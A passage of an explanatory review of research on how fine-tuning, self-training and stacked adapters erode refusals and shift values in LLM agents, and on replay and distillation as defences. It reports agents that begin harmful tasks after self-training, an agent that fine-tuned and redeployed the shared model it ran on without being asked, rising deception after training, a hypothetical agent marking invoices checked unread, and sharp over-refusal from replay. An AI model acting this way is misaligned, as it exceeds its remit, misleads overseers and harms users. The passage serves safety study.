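The first words of the web agents' responses to harmful tasks also changed, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins. Training on records of agent work may be especially damaging to refusal because the records consist mostly of actions, so nearly every example trains the model to start doing something.

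*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Researchers trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage. They had expected that stage to remove most of it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which a language model scores each run for safety and helpfulness. The tasks were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a dangerous way.

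The two studies measured different things, since caution on a legitimate task isn't the same as refusing a harmful one. The safety training also differed, because the ToolEmu agents learned caution while using tools and then had more training in the same setting, whereas most released models learn to refuse mainly in conversation. Safety behaviour may last better if the model learns it in the setting where later training takes place. However, the ToolEmu study covers only one later round of training, not a stack. If each new round kept 84% of the remaining gain, about half of the original gain would be gone after four rounds.

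### Agents that produce their own training data

In both of those studies, people decided what the agents would learn from. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that decide this themselves. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour without any attacker. They point out that adding safety examples to the training data, the usual precaution, is harder when the agent generates that data as it learns.

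The tests of weight updates covered three existing methods. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from rewards based on running the code. In AgentGen, a model generates simulated environments and planning tasks, and an agent trains by attempting those tasks. SEAgent learns to operate desktop software, while a separate component sets it harder tasks as it improves.

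Shao and colleagues mostly compared published models from before and after self-training. In describing their set-up, they do not say whether the training used adapters or changed all the weights, so the results concern self-training in general and are not direct evidence about stacked adapters.

The table gives the results for Absolute-Zero before and after self-training. The first three tests measure the share of safe answers. RedCode-Gen measures the share of 160 malicious-code requests that the model refused, and it was run only on the two coding models.

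| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

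All fourteen scores fell. HarmBench has 400 requests, so the smallest drop there could be due to chance, but the drops are about as large on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000.

The smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one on RedCode-Gen, which looks like the most alarming result. The judge counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no code at all, so even a useless fragment of Python counted as a failure to refuse. A model that has just been trained entirely on writing code will probably write some in response to almost anything. The drop therefore shows that the model stopped refusing, but doesn't show that it produced working malware.

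A bigger problem is that Absolute-Zero started from models with little safety training to lose. These were Qwen's Base and Coder models, not the versions trained as assistants, and they gave unsafe answers to between 30% and 36% of HarmBench requests before any self-training. AgentGen is more relevant because it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a safety-trained model about ten times the size of those in most stacking experiments. Its safety score on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 agent tasks, also fell.

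To see how the loss develops, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers drifted down, and they conclude that the damage accumulates gradually, unlike in Qi and colleagues' supervised training, which did most of its damage in the first ten steps. But Shao and colleagues plotted smoothed curves, which make any sudden drop look gradual. With 400 requests, each measurement also has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is large compared with the total fall of five to seven points.

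Safety fell in all four models after Absolute-Zero training, which is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Earlier evidence suggested that this kind of training leaves refusal mostly intact. The drop was much smaller than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's stacks, where three supervised adapters raised attack success on Llama-3 by 28 points. The starting models were too different for a close comparison, but reinforcement learning still looks less harmful to safety than supervised training.

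### The computer-use agent

SEAgent started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model trained to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 tasks in ten categories from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. Some tasks contain a harmful instruction from the user, and others a danger in the environment, such as a phishing page.

The share of tasks that the agent completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose in eight of the ten categories, most sharply for phishing websites (18.2% to 71.4%) and multimedia (60.0% to 91.7%). It stayed at zero for social media and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for reCAPTCHA tasks.

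The categories are small, and the run counts seem to have changed between the two tests. A rate of 18.2% fits 2 out of 11 runs, while 71.4% fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14. The overall figure is also slightly uncertain, because a plain average of the ten categories gives 39.5% before training and 53.3% after. Neither issue changes the conclusion, because the increase is large enough, but no single category deserves much weight.

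Greater skill could explain part of the rise, since the agent had just learned to use desktop software, but it can't easily explain all of it. Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do the unsafe thing, whether or not it succeeded, and this measure rose in most categories too. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused such instructions, but the self-trained one opened an image editor and began the task.

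This is probably the closest published case to the situation operators should worry about. After learning useful skills from harmless practice, the agent acted on requests it used to refuse. However, this is only one agent, and it went through one course of self-training rather than a series of separate adapters.

### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In the misevolution experiments, people set up the self-training. Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether an agent would start training without being told to, and published the results in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* in September 2026.

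Irregular's test system used two copies of the same open model. One powered an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and the other powered a coding agent that maintained the application. The application initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem. The instruction did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model.

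The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and every future copy of the coding agent.

Irregular gave the agent everything this required, including the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and tools, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix in ordinary code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The behaviour therefore depends on the model and the setup, but a company that hosts its own model and lets an agent maintain the surrounding software could create the right conditions by accident.

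In a separate demonstration, Irregular found that this kind of self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. In another, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it later without access to the source. The first demonstration doesn't show how often an agent's ordinary repairs would remove a learned refusal, or that the model would lose refusal in general.

Sharing one model made the consequences worse, because every service that used it lost the refusal. If each job had had its own adapter on a frozen model, as in a switched stack, a bad repair to the query application would have affected only that application, provided the agent couldn't alter the shared weights or the other adapters.

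### Learning without changing the weights

An agent can become less likely to refuse without any weight update. Shao and colleagues ran two experiments that changed only the text or procedure around the model. Both used RedCode-Gen, so the results are roughly comparable with those from the self-trained coding models.

| What changed | Model | Requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 31.3% → 0.6% |
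| Weights | Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 32.5% → 5.0% |
| Notes from past tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Procedure for answering | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.3% → 5.6% |

The third row is the most striking, because this large model had refused almost everything. It worked on 50 ordinary programming problems over three rounds and wrote notes on what it had learned. With those notes in its context, it refused barely half of the requests for malicious code, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. The experiment had no control run with equally long but irrelevant notes, so it is unclear whether the lessons weakened refusal or whether any long block of programming text would have done the same.

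The last row has a simpler explanation. An automatic search for the best way to solve coding problems produced a procedure in which the model writes three answers and then chooses one. The model tended to choose the more detailed answer, so it passed over refusals. If the three answers were independent and any non-refusal always won, the refusal rate would drop from 36.3% to 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Answers to the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how a procedure that looks harmless can discard refusals that the model still produces.

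Notes can also cause damage suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, its behaviour had deteriorated badly. Shao and colleagues used their logs to trace the change to that refund.

Stored skills carry a similar risk. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five agents that refined their collections of written skills using feedback from harmless tasks. Over 100 steps, the agents' performance on these tasks improved by an average of 9.6 points, but they also carried out more harmful requests. The selection process kept the skills that worked best on the harmless tasks without checking how the revised skills handled harmful ones. Most adapter training also omits this check.

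### How much of the risk comes from the weights?

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these don't establish what caused the failures. Shao and colleagues showed that agents were less safe on average after learning, but did not trace individual failures to particular learning events. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the failures might have happened without the learning.

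SEABench tests agents whose weights never change. A personal assistant works for a fictional user, with access to email, finances, health records and other files. It can learn by rewriting its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. Each of the 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks, during which the agent may make these changes, then five safety tests with learning switched off. A copy that has not learned takes the same tests, and a judge model decides whether a failure resulted from a change the learning agent made.

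In the main result, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the others failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the learning agent would fail, so the zero is due to that selection. A better comparison includes every version of the tests tried during the search. In 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24.3%). Even that eight-point gap may be somewhat too large, because the tests were repeatedly revised during the search to produce such a difference.

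The same data support the criticism of earlier work. In 242 cases, only the agent that had never learned failed, so a single before-and-after pair proves very little about what learning did. Das and colleagues don't fully solve this problem either, and they acknowledge that they can attribute failures only to the learning process as a whole. To attribute a failure to one note or skill, they would need to compare the agent with an otherwise identical one without it.

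Tools and skills had the highest failure rate, at 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote itself a tool that hid private details only if the caller switched that option on. When the agent later used the tool, the failure came from the code, not from any loss of the model's willingness to protect privacy, so a perfectly preserved adapter stack would have behaved the same way.

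So learning of any kind can make an agent less safe, and freezing the weights only makes the damage easier to undo. Some agents already learn both with and without changing their weights. *SIA-W* describes one that first improves its prompts and tools and then trains its weights on feedback from the task. No one has measured what share of the safety loss in such agents comes from training the weights.

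The experiment would need four versions of one agent, combining the released or updated weights with an empty or full set of notes and skills. Let a be the attack success rate, with the first subscript showing whether the weights have changed (1) or not (0), and the second showing the same for the files. The effect of the weights alone is a₁₀ − a₀₀, the effect of the files alone is a₀₁ − a₀₀, and the extra effect of having both is

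a₁₁ − a₁₀ − a₀₁ + a₀₀

If this last term were large and positive, an operator could test the adapters with empty files, test the files on the released model, find both acceptable, and still deploy an unsafe agent. The term could easily be positive if each change reduced the margin by which the model refuses.

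## Do an agent's values change along with its refusals?

A model can become less likely to refuse without becoming less honest, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent that processes invoices has learned through several adapters. It now helps a user forge a receipt, which it would once have refused to do, but it still reports its own mistakes. Another agent still refuses to forge anything, but has started to mark invoices as checked when it hasn't read them. A refusal test would detect the change in the first agent but miss the change in the second.

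A goal is an outcome that an agent works towards across many situations, and one goal may lie behind both its refusals and its honesty. Two agents may both report their mistakes, one to keep its user informed and the other to please a reviewer. They would behave differently only when the reviewer wasn't looking, so an update could replace one goal with the other without changing any test score. Behaviour can also change while goals stay the same. For example, an agent trained on answers that never express doubt may form a habit of not admitting ignorance. Researchers can measure behaviour but have to infer goals from it, so nearly all the evidence is about behaviour.

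Ordinary training can weaken refusal while leaving other values roughly where they were. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 6,000 examples of correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 19 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 31 points on Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan also asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the models would take resources or influence that their task didn't require. The share of answers declining to do so fell by 2 points on Llama and rose by 5 on Qwen, and neither change was reliable. The refusal test had only 35 requests, so the fall on Llama is close to the smallest it could detect.

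Values can also shift while refusals hold steady. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight models on 13 datasets that teach bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving incorrect financial advice. They scored the models on eight behaviours, using questions outside the training subject. Averaged over the datasets, no model's refusal rate moved by more than about 6 points, but deception rose in all eight models, though negligibly in one. On Google's Gemma-4-31B, refusals rose by 1 point, while deception rose by 42.5% of the distance between its starting rate and 100%. A rise of that size would take a model from 60% to 77%; the models' starting rates for deception were between 46% and 70%. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no such shifts.

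### Losses that fall unevenly

An early result was less reassuring about harmless data. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on one of three safety tasks and then on one of three ordinary question-answering tasks, and repeated each pair in the opposite order. The safety tasks were labelling statements about social groups as toxic or not (ToxiGen), answering questions about social bias (BBQ), and responding gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues).

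The safety tasks lost an average of 17.9 points of accuracy when an ordinary task followed. The ordinary tasks lost only 3.8 points when a safety task followed, and the safety task lost more in all nine pairs. Ung and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. If later training moves the weights by Δθ, the error on the first task rises by at most about

½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where ρ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the weights that the first task produced. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper places than the ordinary ones, so the same movement did more damage.

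Some of the loss may be confusion about the format. After training on yes/no questions about general knowledge, the model labelled 53.1% of the ToxiGen statements correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That fits confusion about the task better than a newly acquired prejudice. Briefly retraining on 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original scores, which also suggests that the model still had the knowledge.

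The loss was uneven across social groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one group minus the average loss. After training on school science questions, ToxiGen accuracy fell by 6.9 points on average but by 14.3 points for statements about Muslims. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after all three ordinary tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single gap, since some group always has to come out worst. On BBQ, the gaps were smaller, and the worst-affected category was age in two cases and sexual orientation in the third. An operator who tracks only an average fairness score could miss a serious decline for one group.

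The experiment had only two training stages and started from a model with no earlier safety training. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of behaviour in four released models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained all the weights on maths or code and measured 15 behaviours, including truthfulness, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to accept correction.

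Supervised training moved the scores by an average of 5.0 points and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Supervised training improved 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour and worsened 30. Refusal and the answers to questions about correction, shutdown and power were among the most affected. The answers to those questions are weak evidence about goals because they show only what a model chooses when asked about a hypothetical shutdown.

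A model whose score returns to normal may not have returned to its earlier state. Elcock and colleagues saw sycophancy get worse early in training and then partly recover, while the models' internal representations kept moving away from those of the released version.

Honesty about ignorance seems to fail in much the same way as refusal. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that ordinary training on a subject made models invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge. A simple probe of their activations could still identify those questions, and honesty rebounded sharply after 60 steps of corrective training. The original training had mostly damaged the models' tendency to admit ignorance rather than their ability to detect it.

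### Emergent misalignment

An agent that learns from its own work may train on bad examples. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending crimes to someone who wanted money quickly. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad misconduct like this, it is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course, so the model seems to respond to what the examples imply about their author.

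Lost refusals don't explain emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. The two problems can still occur together. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B complied with 13% of harmful requests before training, 21% after training on correct medical advice and 38% after training on harmful advice.

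It matters a great deal how much bad data it takes, because an agent's work records will rarely be all good or all bad. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data cut an honesty score by 25% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Kaplan found no such sensitivity. He replaced increasing shares of the correct medical advice with subtly harmful advice and measured how much less often Qwen3.5-9B turned down unneeded resources or influence, compared with the version trained only on correct advice:

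| Share of harmful advice | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The two studies measured different behaviour in different models, so neither refutes the other. No one can yet say what share of bad examples is safe.

The table also shows that reasoning before answering can hide a change in values. At 75%, the same weights produced a 30-point shift with reasoning off but no apparent shift with reasoning on. About 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the shift. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers directly. If that is right, an agent that trains on its own reasoning as well as its answers may show the shift even with reasoning on.

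Researchers also disagree about how avoidable emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that misalignment appears after the model has nearly finished learning the task. In their medical experiments, stopping earlier avoided untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They found larger models more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two newest of the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested changed least. Early stopping is sensible for a single adapter, but an agent that learns indefinitely has no final training step to stop before.

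### Do bad lessons from several fields add up?

A stack might contain adapters that each learned from slightly bad data in a different field. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the effects of such training reinforce each other in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf first looked for something in the released model that the fields might share. He ran the model twice on the same answers about code, medicine, finance and sport, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's activations on them reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each field, he kept the four strongest directions of that difference. The sets from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

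These shared directions, which he calls a persona subspace, appear to carry emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the method may block any bad character, including the narrow one in the training data. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers, which suggests the change is easier to prevent than to undo.

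Nadaf then trained one adapter on bad data from all four fields. For comparison, he trained a separate adapter on each field's share of the same data and merged the four by task arithmetic. He measured how much more likely each model was to produce a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, using the natural logarithm of their probability.

| Adapter | Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers |
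|---|---|
| Trained on four fields of bad data together | 128.2 |
| Merged from four adapters, each trained on one bad field | 115.6 |
| Trained on four fields of harmless data together | 115.2 |

The merged adapter scored lower than three of the four adapters that went into it, so merging diluted their effects. It also scored almost the same as the adapter trained on harmless data, which means most of the rise on this measure comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Training on the bad fields together raised the score by about 13 more units. The fields reinforced each other only when the model learned them together, and then by only about a tenth of the total.

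Even this small effect depends on how it is measured. When Nadaf also took into account the probability of good answers, the jointly trained adapter scored 9.2 units below the merged one. A judge model rated 26.9% of the jointly trained adapter's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for the single-field adapters, but that gap could be due to chance. The rate was 41.0% for an adapter trained on only code and finance, and 1.0% for the one trained on harmless data. Bad data clearly does damage, but the results don't show that the damage grows with the number of fields. This is mildly good news for operators of merged stacks, though it comes from a single merge on one 14-billion-parameter model.

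Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained LoRA adapters for the same model in three successive rounds, on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and prevent it from returning in the third round. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third round, so the sound advice had given it no lasting resistance. Its answers to openly harmful questions changed little, another case of values changing while refusals mostly stayed the same. The exact rates are unreliable because the main test repeats just eight questions many times.

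Blocking the mechanism may not last either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed internal features linked to misalignment during training. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training.

### Three routes to changed values

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and others, argues more broadly that values could change after release. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen, and the amount of evidence for each varies widely.

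One premise is that developers lose control over what the agent learns after release. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits. Afterwards, a continually learning agent trains mostly on its job, using data that nobody has selected with values in mind. This premise is already realistic, since Cursor's Composer learns from users' sessions.

The argument also assumes that some jobs reward bad conduct, as billing by the hour can tempt people to overstate their time. Experiments support this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training a model to satisfy users weakened the link between the facts available to it and what it claimed, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training made the model less likely to report the truth, not less able to recognise it. Subramani and Arike's example is an agent that learned to help a simulated student with homework while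 avoiding obvious signs of AI use.

Finally, a habit learned on the job has to spread to other situations. Research on emergent misalignment shows that this can happen, but mostly after training on data that was bad throughout, whereas most jobs would include plenty of honest work.

An agent's values could also change through reflection. Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value, as when someone moves from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. Subramani and Arike expect agents to question their subgoals because doing so is useful, and think this questioning will sometimes reach the agents' deepest aims. It could start when helpfulness conflicts with honesty, or when an agent meets a situation for which people have no clear preferences. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does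 when it expresses the hope, in the constitution for its Claude models, that Claude will endorse its own values after careful reflection.

A continually learning agent can keep its conclusions in its notes or weights, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends. The last premise is that people would reject some of those conclusions. Only the premise about memory has solid support, because agents already store notes. The rest of the argument relies largely on analogies with human philosophers, and Subramani and Arike acknowledge that several researchers disagree that agents will reflect on their goals at all.

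Values could also spread from one copy of an agent to another through shared memories or weight updates. Coding agents already read shared files of notes, and in Irregular's experiment an agent retrained the model that powered all its future copies. Alex Mallen argues that values which give an agent a reason to influence its successors are especially likely to reach them, and that most such values are dangerous. So far, this argument rests on reasoning and observed cases, such as the chatbot personas Adele Lopez documented, which persuaded users to post prompts that others could use to recreate them.

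These processes could compound if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, turned it into a general aim through reflection and passed that aim to its copies. Every step would have to happen, and the step from habit to general aim has the least evidence. Jobs that reward bad conduct are a more immediate concern for operators.

### Character training during deployment

Character training teaches a model to behave consistently as a particular kind of assistant, such as an honest and considerate one. Subramani and Arike suggest that developers could continue it after release, in a loop like Cursor's, by doing a small amount before shipping each day's new version. A later post in the sequence, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, calls for character training that is much harder to override, even by fine-tuning the weights directly.

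The experiments partially support this idea. A short period of training restored honesty, so frequent small corrections might be enough, though Rao and colleagues' third round suggests they would have to continue as long as the agent learns. The content of the training also matters. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat, but it was still misaligned when it acted as an agent. Daily character training consisting only of conversations could have the same result.

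Subramani and Arike consider all three routes much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and unreadable. An operator can bound an adapter stack but can't read it, so a changed aim would be harder to notice there than in a file of notes. A disadvantage of text is that an agent could copy its files, and with them its values, more easily than its weights.

Subramani and Arike think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates unless such agents turn out to be much more capable. Composer's frequent updates give some reason to doubt this, although Cursor runs that training itself and tests each version.

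Continual learning could also improve an agent's values. A developer who saw an agent behave badly in a new situation could retrain it promptly instead of adding another line to its instructions. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest. But Subramani and Arike caution that methods that teach an agent new skills well may not correct its values equally well.

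## Does rehearsing safety examples during each update prevent the loss?

Ordinary task data contains no refusals, so the obvious remedy is to add some harmful requests paired with refusals. In the most informative test on stacked adapters, models trained this way complied with fewer harmful requests after three updates than at release, but they also refused many more harmless ones.

### What each method adds to training

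Ordinary task training minimises cross-entropy (CE), which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado add two terms:

L = CE(task answers) + β · CE(stored answers) + α · MSE(current scores, released scores)

The β term is replay, which trains the model on a small store of safety examples with prepared answers. The α term is distillation, which uses the same examples to measure the mean squared error (MSE) between the scores the current model gives every possible next word and the scores the released model gave. Setting α or β to zero switches off that term.

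Other methods restrict different things. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restricts the weights themselves by adding a penalty to the task error:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ,safe is its value after safety training. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the safety behaviour depends on that weight. Moving a weight with a high Fᵢ therefore adds a larger penalty.

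Learning without forgetting (LwF) restricts the model's internal activations h on the new task's own inputs x, so it needs no safety examples:

β · ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, changes the training step instead of the error. It calculates one gradient on the task and one on stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, meaning that they conflict, it replaces the task gradient with

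g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

Gradient projection removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient. With g_task = (1, −1) and g_safe = (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to g_safe. A very small step in that direction leaves the error on the stored examples unchanged, but a larger step may change it.

### One update after safety training

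In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared these methods over a single round of task training. They took pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B and gave them safety training on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from the public WildJailbreak dataset. They then trained rank-8 adapters on school maths, film-review sentiment or Python code. In a second set of runs, a tenth of the task data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. Methods that needed stored safety examples had 250, or 500 for code.

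The table gives attack success on Llama-2, first with clean task data and then with contaminated data.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.0% / 76.7% | 6.2% / 78.3% | 46.4% / 86.9% |
| Distillation on safety examples | 0.5% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 16.6% | 1.6% / 15.0% | 0.4% / 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 2.7% | 2.1% / 2.1% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
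| EWC | 44.8% / not tested | 1.6% / not tested | 8.7% / not tested |

Distillation on stored examples did best overall. It reduced maths accuracy by less than three points on clean data, and it kept attack success low on Mistral (7.1%, against 83.7% with standard training) and Gemma (4.0% against 78.8%). It needed few stored examples. On contaminated maths data, attack success was 3.5% with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250. A-GEM was nearly as good on clean data but much worse on contaminated data, where the harmful examples train the model to comply with the same kind of request that the stored examples train it to refuse.

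The LwF results look wrong, so its apparent resistance to contamination deserves little trust. Its attack success rates are identical with clean and contaminated data on all three tasks, and so are its accuracies on maths and sentiment. Separate training runs are very unlikely to match exactly, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the maths data instead of a tenth, attack success under LwF jumped to 55.6%, while distillation held it to 3.5%.

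EWC was the weakest method on clean maths data, and it cut the share of coding problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. It did little better with stacked adapters, raising the safety score after three tasks only from 43.6 to 52.1 in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment. This may be because EWC judges a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which depends on the size of the gradient. The gradient is small wherever the model is already confident, so EWC may give low importance to the weights behind the model's most confident refusals.

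The models protected by distillation were safer but over-refused more. After contaminated training, they refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% or less after standard training. Alssum and colleagues do not report this rate for the models before task training, so it is unknown how much the training changed it.

These results all come from a single update, not a stack of adapters. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the stored examples came from the same dataset originally used to train the models to refuse. An operator who downloads a released model rarely has that dataset.

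### Replay and distillation across three adapters

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested both signals on the same three-adapter sequences in which the unprotected model had lost much of its refusal behaviour. For each adapter, they mixed the 5,000 task examples with the same 500 WildJailbreak examples. Of the WildJailbreak examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They kept only requests that the released model already handled correctly. Distillation always used the released model's scores, not the latest version's, so the target stayed the same as adapters were added.

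These are the results after three adapters, averaged over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on OR-Bench-hard:

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama-3: attack success | Llama-3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (released model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
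| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay almost eliminated compliance with plain harmful requests on both models. It also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests in the test. Llama-3 already refused most of those at release, so its small rise there understates replay's effect. On the easier XSTest collection, Llama-3's over-refusal rate went from 4.8% to 24.9% with replay, 4.5% with distillation and 10.5% with both.

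Distillation left each model close to where it started. Combining replay with distillation kept most of replay's safety gain, but on Mistral it removed only about six points of over-refusal. The pattern was similar on Gemma-2-9B, which was tested in a single task order. Replay lowered attack success from the released model's 2.1% to 1.2% but raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6%. Distillation left attack success at 2.1% and raised over-refusal to 82.4%.

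The protection did not stop the models from learning. On Mistral, average code-completion scores stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training. The protection also made task order matter much less. With both signals on, final attack success across all six orders ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama-3, whereas the unprotected Llama-3 ended between 19.6% and 52.1%. An operator who watched only task scores would miss the rise in over-refusal.

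Mistral's d′, which measures how well it tells toxic requests from harmless ones, was about 1.7 at release, 0.7 after three unprotected adapters, and 1.9 after three adapters with replay. The last figure could easily be off by 0.3 because it depends on the handful of toxic requests that the model did not refuse. Replay seems to have kept Mistral from getting worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, but it did not clearly make the model better at this than it was at release. Most of Mistral's fall from 52.1% to 1.0% therefore probably came from refusing more requests of both kinds.

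That trade-off may suit a company that handles dangerous biological data, but it could be terrible for a customer-service agent. The OR-Bench-hard refusal rate overstates the effect on ordinary work because nearly all of that benchmark's requests are borderline. But even with distillation added, Mistral refused 17% of XSTest requests, which is still a lot for a useful assistant.

### Why distillation preserves the faults too

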